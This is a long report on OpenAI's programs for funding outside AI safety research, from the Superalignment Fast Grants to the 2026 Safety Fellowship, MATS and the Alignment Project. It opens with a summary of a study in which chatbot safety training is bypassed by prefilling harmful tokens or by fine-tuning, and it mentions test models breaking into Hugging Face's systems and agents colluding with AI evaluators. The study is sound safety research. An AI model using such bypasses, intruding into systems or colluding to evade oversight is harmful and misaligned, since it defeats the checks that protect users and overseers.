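The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmful. Two chatbots with safety training, versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" in about 96% of cases. The researchers then took the base versions of the same models, which had no safety training, and forced each response to begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests without the forced opening, and to 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

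A model trained on a large amount of ordinary text is unlikely to follow a refusal with instructions for a crime, so a developer can make it look safe by teaching it little more than how to start its answers.

To find out whether developers' training had done this, the researchers compared each safe model with its base version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the safe model gives each possible next token t the probability P(t) and the base model gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)), which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safe model behaved much like the base model.

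Attackers can exploit this. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chance that the safe models would continue with harmful material rose from almost zero to over 50%. Further training was even more effective. When the researchers trained the Llama 2 chatbot on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This training changed the model's output most in the early tokens of its answers.

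Qi and colleagues blamed the way developers train models. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning does not fill the gap, because a model that has learned to refuse almost never begins a harmful answer and so has little chance to be penalized for continuing one. When the researchers added examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the models often resisted common attacks better. Limiting how much further training could change the first few tokens also helped protect against attacks that rely on such training.

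The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the researchers used another AI system as the judge. But the experiment in which they forced a refusal is hard to explain any other way.

It is less clear that this work was superalignment. It dealt with a fault in existing chatbots that people could easily recognize, whereas the grants were meant for a future when people could not tell good behavior from bad. Burns had complained that experiments on current models missed such problems. Still, shallow training is a concern for later systems too, because a model that learns only how to begin its answers would pass most tests without being safe. OpenAI had allowed both kinds of research, so a winner could do good safety work that had little to do with superhuman AI.

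### Who won

The $10 million could have paid for anywhere from five awards of $2 million to 100 awards of $100,000. If spent entirely on fellowships, it would have paid for 66. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many awards it made or how many went to graduate students.

Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, was one recipient. According to *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a press release of 18 September, he was about to begin a project to prepare for AI that surpasses human intelligence. The university's engineering school identified his funding as a Superalignment Fast Grant when it reported that he had made Forbes magazine's 30 Under 30 Asia list for 2025. Meng said his group was working on alignment and wanted to develop new training methods for superintelligent systems that are "both safe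 and beneficial".

The press release came seven months after the deadline and six months after OpenAI had said it would give its answers. OpenAI may not have been slow, since a university can take months to sign a contract and its press office may delay the announcement. Still, the timing suggests that some of the funded work began well after May 2024, when, according to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team.

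A second winner, identified by the initials RS, co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a long survey published in July 2024. In the acknowledgments, RS thanked Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" for support. The survey covers technical problems that matter to AI policymakers, which was not one of the research directions OpenAI had named. RS may have done the funded research separately, since researchers normally thank whoever paid for their time, even if the paper was not what the funder had in mind.

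The survey also shows that a single acknowledgment reveals little about how a paper was funded. OpenAI's grant supported one co-author, who had at least one other source of funding. The other authors thanked public research councils in Britain and the United States, the Canadian institute CIFAR, Google, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and several more. The survey therefore can't sensibly be credited to the Fast Grants, either in whole or in any fixed share.

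### Were the winners new to alignment?

OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field, but two winners are too few to show whether it did. In 2025, after winning the grant, Meng called alignment the subject of his research, which doesn't show whether he was new to it when he won. Unlike the first Scholars, he was not new to AI, since he was already a professor with his own research group. RS's grant may have been a fellowship or an ordinary grant.

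People already in the field had good reason to apply. One commenter on Yadav's post encouraged independent researchers and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that has long funded AI safety work, to seek the money because the commenter thought the movement needed funding from outside its own community. A grant to such an organisation might pay for valuable research, but it would not add anyone to the field, and it might replace money the organisation would have raised elsewhere.

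A professor who changes subject can bring several doctoral students along, so the number of winners understates how many people a grant could attract. The number may also overstate it, because the list of directions was broad and a group could relabel a project it had already planned, describing ordinary work on making models reliable as alignment. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who the winners were and comparing what they published before February 2024 with what they published afterwards.

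### Acknowledgments in place of a list

There is no official list of winners, so the best way to find them is through the acknowledgments in papers. OpenAI required winners to make their results public, and academics usually name their funders, so a patient search should turn up many of the papers. An acknowledgment is also better evidence than a line on a personal website, because every co-author has had the chance to correct it.

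A list built this way would still leave out winners who had not finished, those whose experiments had failed and those who built software instead of writing a paper. These cases matter most for judging whether the money was well spent. The list would also favor large, well-connected research groups, which publish more papers and thank more funders on each. It would seldom show the size of a grant. Authors also use different names for the program, and "Superalignment grant" could mean either the fellowship or an ordinary award.

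The acknowledgments could show that the grants paid for a particular kind of research, but not how often. If ten papers on interpretability and two on scalable oversight acknowledged OpenAI funding, interpretability might have received most of the money, or research on it might just lead to papers faster.

Other funders have published more. Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's organisations, launched an AI safety program in 2025, also worth $10 million. Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that it had selected 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. If the Fast Grants averaged the same, they would also have funded about 27 projects, though the $150,000 fellowships would have raised that number.

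The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a fuller account of the first round of its Alignment Project, a later fund for the same field. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, funded 60 (about 7%) and published the names of all the winners. AISI took longer to choose than OpenAI had promised to, because it helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert review.

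OpenAI could have published similar figures with little effort, since it should have been able to learn from the winners' applications and quarterly emails what they had planned and how far they had got.

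## The 2024 departures and what happened to each program

OpenAI had promised to answer applicants for the Superalignment Fast Grants by 17 March 2024. Two months after that date, it disbanded the team behind the grants. No more Superalignment Fellowships seem to have followed. The team's breakup is the obvious explanation, but the grants' terms and the timing of later funding allow for others. The Scholars program had ended long before, and OpenAI kept recruiting for the Residency.

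### The superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems. To check their methods, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their tests detected them.

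OpenAI also invited people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment to join the team, telling them it was time to "make the switch". Researchers from OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined too, so Jonathan Ward, the former Scholar and Fellow who went to the earlier team in 2022, may have been a member.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the Superalignment team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused.

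Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had too little from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for more, and he played no part in running the team after Thanksgiving.

OpenAI launched the Fast Grants three weeks after Thanksgiving and credited Sutskever as a contributor. If Kahn's sources were right, the team was offering students $75,000 each for research costs when it couldn't get the chips it wanted for its own work and had lost one of its two leaders.

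The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike made the same complaint about compute under his own name. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike posted "I resigned" the same day, according to Fortune (2024), and gave his reasons that Friday. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security and monitoring.

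OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Quartz, OpenAI confirmed the decision to Wired and said other research efforts would absorb the team's work.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on the Saturday. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models grew more powerful, and that they would accept release delays if a model had not met their safety standard. They also wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", in the statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

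Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about how to make later ones safe. The superalignment team had been created to prepare for systems that did not yet exist. Leike defended that long-range research, but he also asked for more work on security and monitoring, which a company needs for the models it already has.

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued that it might help to move the researchers into OpenAI's wider research division instead of keeping them apart. Safety researchers who work with the people training a model can raise problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to protect their time from product deadlines, and Holmes agreed that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

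More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024 and was a critic of the company, so his numbers are approximate. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

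John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped write the 2018 call for Fellows, also left. He joined Anthropic, where Leike already worked, according to Fortune (2024).

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed two more teams whose work touched on safety. One, the AGI Readiness team, advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving to do policy research outside the industry. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes him as writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready".

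OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and reassigned its other members, Quartz reported. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, a company spokesperson supported Brundage's decision to leave and said independent research would give him wider influence.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards because she saw no opening at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she testified at a trial that she was told at the end of 2024 that the superalignment team would be disbanded too. This conflicts with reports from May 2024 that the team had been disbanded. The May date is more reliable because OpenAI confirmed it at the time, whereas Campbell was recalling events from more than a year before.

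Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Achiam had written the essay for beginners in *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, the course OpenAI taught to the 2019 Scholars and Fellows. OpenAI disbanded his team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". He was due to leave OpenAI in July 2026, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which cited WIRED.

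The superalignment team's real successors were the research groups that took in its members, and OpenAI was still hiring for alignment and safety teams in September 2026. The Next Web called Mission Alignment the successor, but the two teams had little in common. OpenAI described Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*.

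### What became of the 20% pledge

OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge, but it does not appear to have published figures to confirm this. The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it might own later. The wording did not specify how the company would spread that amount over four years, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never found out. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

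The difference matters because OpenAI has been buying compute so quickly. If it spread the 20% evenly over four years, and its total compute had grown tenfold since July 2023, the yearly 5% would be half a percent of the new total. OpenAI could also wait until shortly before July 2027 to use most of the pledged compute and still meet the pledge as worded.

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). The senators left out the original pledge's words "secured to date" and made its purpose much wider than superintelligence. OpenAI answered that it would keep the commitment and that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman said the same on 1 August in a post that NDTV reproduced.

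The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company called the superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. The announcement is harder to reconcile with a purpose as broad as "safety", because OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and wrote that the new team's work was in addition to making current models safer. Under the 2024 wording, compute used to test ChatGPT for harmful answers could count towards the 20%.

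Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, after OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and built a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. This compute does go to safety, but it doesn't fulfil the 2023 pledge, which was for a fixed quantity of compute for research. The amount used for monitoring varies with the work that OpenAI chooses to monitor.

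### Who was left to run the grants

OpenAI credited 18 people on the Fast Grants announcement. At least six of them had left by the end of August 2024.

| Contributor | Gone by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Mid-May 2024 | OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking |
| Pavel Izmailov | May 2024 | One of that spring's departures |
| William Saunders | May 2024 | Later joined Kokotajlo in criticising OpenAI's opposition to a California AI safety bill |
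| Ilya Sutskever | Announced 14 May 2024 | Founded a company called Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Announced 14 May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | August 2024 | On Goldman's list of safety researchers who had left |
| Bobby Wu | Unclear | Goldman lists a Jeffrey Wu, who may be someone else |
| Sherry Lachman, Aleksander Madry, Chris Clark, Nat McAleese, Lisa Pan, Janine Korovesis, Elie Georges, Kayla Wood, Kendra Rimbach, Thomas Degry, Ruby Chen | No date known | Not on Goldman's list of departures |

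The six included some of the people most important to the program. Aschenbrenner, the first person OpenAI credited, wrote at the launch that he was "excited to have made this happen". He left within about two months of the date by which OpenAI had promised its decisions. All of the six except Saunders had co-written *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper behind the first research direction on OpenAI's list. A student who started a fellowship on that subject in September 2024 could not have met any of those five at OpenAI's office hours.

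The other 12 may well have been enough to keep the grants going. OpenAI did not give their roles, but paying winners and reading a short quarterly email from each does not take a research team. Some of the 12 may have left without press coverage, since reporters were mostly interested in well-known researchers.

### Payments and contact after May 2024

A one-year fellowship awarded on the promised date would have run until at least March 2025, ten months after OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team. Fellows therefore did most of their work after the people who designed the program had left or moved to other jobs.

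OpenAI seems to have honored at least one award. The University of Virginia announced Yu Meng's grant four months after the team closed, and it would be unlikely to announce a grant that OpenAI had withdrawn. The grant to RS, who thanked OpenAI in a survey published in July 2024, is weaker evidence because OpenAI could have paid it before May.

Neither case shows what happened to the student fellowships. No winner is known to have complained that the money stopped, and a student who had lost a $75,000 stipend would have had good reason to complain. But this is only weak evidence that the payments continued, because students might avoid criticising a company they hoped to work for.

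The money may also not have depended on the team. OpenAI had announced the full $10 million in advance, and if the commenter under Yadav's post was right, at least half came from Eric Schmidt's side.

The promised contact with OpenAI's researchers was easier to disrupt. OpenAI had planned a Slack group and office hours, and nothing public shows whether either continued past the summer. Researchers who had moved to other teams could have stayed in the Slack group, but their new managers had less reason to give them time for it.

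### Why there seems to have been no second round

OpenAI does not appear to have opened a second round of Fast Grants or offered a new class of Superalignment Fellowships. This too is inferred from the lack of any announcement, but the inference is stronger here than it is for payments, because an open competition has to invite applications, while a funder can keep paying existing winners without telling anyone. OpenAI could have quietly extended some of the first fellowships, since it had said it hoped to continue the program "if this goes well".

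One explanation is that the program ended with its team. A decision about a second year would have fallen in late 2024 or early 2025, after Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever had left and could no longer argue for it. The name would also have been awkward for a company that no longer had a superalignment team. But OpenAI said other teams had taken on the work, and any of them could have revived the grants under a different name.

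OpenAI may also have budgeted for only one round. It announced a fixed sum and a single deadline, and it had first meant part of the money for prizes. Its hope of continuing applied to the fellowship and was conditional, so it broke no promise by stopping. But it had told students that the fellowship was for one year "in the first instance", an odd phrase if it had already decided against another.

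According to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, the fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. That may be more than OpenAI itself spent on the Fast Grants, if Schmidt paid half. The money could have replaced the program, but it came 21 months after the team closed, and it pays for grants of up to £1 million, which are closer to the old awards for laboratories than to a student's stipend.

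OpenAI also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with its own AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, including the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents. These awards went to organisations for work on subjects the fund had chosen, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, so they did not replace funding that let graduate students pick their own projects. As far as is known, OpenAI did not offer outside researchers individual stipends for safety work again until it announced the Safety Fellowship in April 2026.

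The most likely account combines the first two explanations. OpenAI had paid for one round, so someone inside the company had to ask for more money for a second, and the people most likely to ask had left. Replacement by another program explains little, since a company that had only changed how it funded outside research would probably not have waited nearly two years to start the new program. An internal budget from 2023 or an email to the winners about a second year could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published either.

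### Scholars, Fellows and the Residency

OpenAI replaced Scholars and Fellows with the Residency in 2022, two years before Leike resigned, so the 2024 departures cannot explain why those programs ended. The last Scholars had finished in April 2021. Sutskever had publicly supported replacing the two programs with the Residency.

OpenAI kept recruiting for the Residency during the 2024 departures. Jacqueline Hehir, the Residency's manager, held her information session in August, the same month Goldman reported that nearly half of the safety staff had left. In October, Brundage announced the end of the AGI Readiness team during the ten days when OpenAI was accepting applications for the 2025 Residency. The company advertised the program again in December 2025.

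The Residency was less exposed to the departures than the fellowship because it supplied people to every research team. When OpenAI closed one team, Hehir could place residents on another. She was also still running it, whereas the Fast Grants had lost Aschenbrenner.

The closures may have affected the few residents who wanted to work on safety. After May 2024, a physicist with that interest could no longer join a team devoted to superintelligence, though Hehir could still try to join one of the remaining alignment or safety teams. Outsiders can't tell whether fewer residents went into safety after 2024.

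## The OpenAI Safety Fellowship of 2026

On 6 April 2026, almost two years after it disbanded the Superalignment team, OpenAI again offered to pay individual outsiders to do safety research. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship was a pilot that would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and the company promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July.

### Pay, computing power and mentors

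OpenAI's announcement did not state the size of the stipend and referred applicants to the form. Scholars World, a Nigerian scholarship-listing site unconnected to OpenAI Scholars, seems to have copied the form's terms, which it gives as a stipend of $3,850 a week and compute worth up to about $15,000 a month. The same figures appear in crypto.news' *OpenAI Is Paying Researchers to Find What Could Go Wrong*. The copy is probably accurate, because it also matches a passage that Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* (2026) quotes from OpenAI.

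The stipend comes to about $81,000 over 21 weeks, or roughly $16,700 a month. That is a little less than a resident earns and about twice the $8,400 that Constellation pays its Astra fellows, who work in the same Berkeley building with a similar compute budget. OpenAI's fellows have to work full-time. They can work remotely, though OpenAI preferred Berkeley because mentors could meet them there. It also offered help with visas, including the J-1 for exchange visitors.

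Scholars World's copy names 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. One is Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2024 study showing that safety training mostly changed the first few words of a chatbot's answers. None of the 16 was among the 18 people OpenAI credited on the Fast Grants announcement.

Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They get credits for its API, the paid service programmers use to send requests to its models, and can use open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect. They can therefore test how a released OpenAI model behaves, but can't examine its internal signals, compare it with earlier versions from training, or study a model before release.

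A Safety Fellow could still repeat Qi's study, since he and his colleagues tested only models that anyone could download. But a fellow who wanted to know whether OpenAI's own safety training was just as shallow could only look for signs of it from the outside.

### Who could apply and who got in

OpenAI wanted people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy, human-computer interaction and related fields. Applicants had to program well in Python, supply references and have some research experience, but they did not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. After an initial review, they went through technical tests and interviews, then a live interview with possible mentors.

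The form also described a good candidate as someone "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research". OpenAI had asked Superalignment applicants to explain why their projects mattered for alignment, but not to plan a career in safety. Of the five programs, the Safety Fellowship comes closest to selecting people for what they want to do afterwards. Neither the announcement nor the copied form mentions a job at OpenAI.

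OpenAI does not seem to have named the fellows or said how many it chose. Its announcement page still listed nobody in late August, a month after decisions were due. The program should have been in its twelfth week by early December 2026. Fellows may have mentioned the fellowship on personal pages that are hard to find.

If each of the 16 mentors took one fellow and every fellow used the full compute budget, the pilot would cost around $2.4 million, about a quarter of the Fast Grants' $10 million. This estimate is rough because mentors could also take two fellows each, or none.

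### How it differs from the Superalignment Fellowship

| | Superalignment Fellowship | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Graduate students | Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside OpenAI |
| Stipend | $75,000 | About $81,000 |
| Compute and research costs | $75,000 | Up to about $71,000, for compute |
| Length | 1 year, with a possible extension | Just under 5 months |
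| Guidance | Slack group and office hours planned | OpenAI mentors throughout |
| Topics | Aligning superhuman AI, through a long list of directions | Safety of existing and future systems |
| Required result | Public results | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
| Time to apply | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Promised decision | Within 4 weeks | Within 12 weeks |

Both fellowships cost about $150,000 per person, but a Safety Fellow receives the money in less than half the time. The higher monthly stipend makes sense because OpenAI was trying to attract people such as experienced security engineers, who would have to leave well-paid jobs.

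The graduate students had more freedom to choose their research. A Safety Fellow has to interest a particular mentor before getting a place, so a good project that none of the 16 mentors wanted to supervise would probably fail at the last interview. In return, the fellow gets regular advice from someone who does this research for a living.

Five months is also a short time to finish a paper. Even six months was too short for the Scholar who set out to study how AI systems change people's values. A newcomer who has to produce something substantial by February would be wise to take on part of the mentor's current research. That makes a finished result more likely and steers fellows towards questions OpenAI is already studying.

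### From superhuman systems to privacy and misuse

The Superalignment grants addressed a problem that did not yet exist, AI systems whose work people could no longer judge. For the Safety Fellowship, OpenAI asked for research on "existing and future systems" and named seven priority areas: safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, methods that protect privacy, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. It did not define these terms, but "scalable mitigations" probably means safeguards that still work when millions of people use a model.

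Robustness was on both lists, and oversight of agents continues the older work on scalable oversight. The 2026 list leaves out interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, which was the first direction in 2023. However, the list ends with "among others", and at least one potential mentor, Tom Dupre la Tour, works on interpretability.

Privacy and misuse differ from superalignment in that a person can see when something has gone wrong, such as when a model reveals someone's medical history or helps a criminal write malicious software. These failures are hard to prevent reliably, but specialists from outside AI may already know part of how to do it. That helps explain why OpenAI recruited from cybersecurity and social science.

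The change also fits the emphasis Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put on empirical testing after Jan Leike resigned. In the Safety Fellowship's announcement, OpenAI said it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. But AI systems had also changed. In 2023, agents that worked alone for hours were mostly a prospect, and by 2026 companies were using them. Someone who had worried about superhuman systems in 2023 could reasonably work on supervising agents in 2026, because it is an early form of the same problem.

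A drawback of the broader list is that a fellow could spend the whole program on a privacy method that any company with customers would want anyway. OpenAI did not say how many places it would give to each area. If most fellows chose privacy or ethics, the program would still be about AI safety under the definition used here, but it would do little to replace the work the Superalignment Fellowship had funded.

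### The New Yorker investigation

On the morning of 6 April, The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 PM, according to The Next Web, and Farrow drew attention to the timing.

According to Tech Brew, the investigation used memos by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. It reported that the Superalignment team received about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, rather than the 20% the company had pledged. This estimate quantifies the shortage that Kahn's sources described in 2024.

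Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's tax filings no longer listed safety among the company's most significant activities or included the word "safely" in its mission statement. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

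OpenAI could not have arranged mentors, a workspace and visa support in a few hours, so the investigation did not cause the fellowship. But the company may have timed the announcement to coincide with the article. Altman had spoken to the magazine, so he knew it was coming, and an announcement about safety would be useful on the day it appeared. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI planned this.

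### Can outside fellows replace a safety team?

Published criticism, mainly from journalists, focuses on what the fellowship cannot do. The Next Web described it as directing outsiders to safety questions "at arm's length" while leaving the company's internal safety teams as they were. crypto.news made a similar argument, citing fellows' lack of system access. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how fellows' findings would reach the people who make its products.

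That omission is the most serious weakness. An employee who finds a fault in a model during training can ask colleagues to fix it or delay the release. A Safety Fellow may find the same fault only after release, and must then publish it or persuade a mentor to raise it with the company. The terms don't require anyone at OpenAI to act on what a fellow finds.

The crypto.news headline that OpenAI's internal safety teams are "already gone" is exaggerated. OpenAI had disbanded its teams for superintelligence, readiness and the company's mission, but it still has safety and alignment teams. Their researchers, who test, monitor and train its models, now mentor the fellows.

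OpenAI described the fellowship as a pilot to fund independent research and train new people for the field, not as a replacement for anything. It wanted work that would be relevant to researchers elsewhere. Given those aims, the lack of internal access has an advantage, because fellows who use only public models can publish methods that other people can check and repeat, while an employee's best work may depend on models or data that nobody else can see.

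The independence is partial, because OpenAI selects and pays the fellows and supplies their mentors. Neither the announcement nor the copied form explains whether the company may review a paper before publication. A fellow hoping for a job at OpenAI might also hesitate to publish something that would embarrass the company.

When The Next Web covered the launch, OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims. Altman had told The New Yorker that his outlook did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The fellowship's announcement was more definite about safety than this remark, which is too vague to be a defence of the fellowship.

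Access became an issue again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced a separate pilot for outside evaluators. Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Limited access hinders evaluators more than fellows who study public models, because evaluators have to check a company's safety claims.

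### OpenAI's mentors at MATS

OpenAI's staff also teach newcomers through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), an independent nonprofit that pairs fellows with mentors from several AI companies and research groups. Its autumn 2026 program ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for compute, and housing, meals and travel.

MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* gives a tentative list of 18 mentors from the company. Nine of them are also among the 16 potential mentors for the Safety Fellowship.

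The example projects show what these researchers want help with. In one, an agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and an AI evaluator decides whether to grant its requests for permission to reach something outside. Researchers can study whether the evaluator makes better decisions than a person, how the agent behaves after a refusal, and whether the two AI systems might collude. Other projects involve attacks that get past a model's safeguards, or the checks that stop banned users from returning with new accounts. People who write better than they program can do conceptual work on automated AI research and the concentration of power.

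Some suggested projects build tests using real usage data from OpenAI's products. MATS does not say whether its fellows would see that data or only the finished tests.

MATS requires strong research ability and an interest in AI safety. It matches people to mentors by specific shared interests, which count for more than general enthusiasm. Experience with language models is only one of several preferred backgrounds, so newcomers to machine learning can apply, but someone with no research experience would struggle.

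The odds of admission are poor in any case. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programs of this kind accept 3 to 10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000. OpenAI has not published an acceptance rate for the Safety Fellowship. It accepted about 1% of applicants to its first Scholars cohort, so a newcomer's chances may not have changed much since 2018, even though there are now many more programs.

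### The Alignment Project

OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project, enough to pay for about 50 Safety Fellows. A government body runs the Alignment Project and OpenAI is one of its funders, so research can receive money even if no OpenAI researcher wants to supervise it.

The fund is the least suitable of the three for a newcomer working alone, because its large project grants suit people who already have a research post. An established mathematician or computer scientist who had never worked on alignment could be a strong candidate. A software engineer who wanted to change careers would more likely enter through a job on someone else's funded project, and would do better to apply directly to MATS or the Safety Fellowship.
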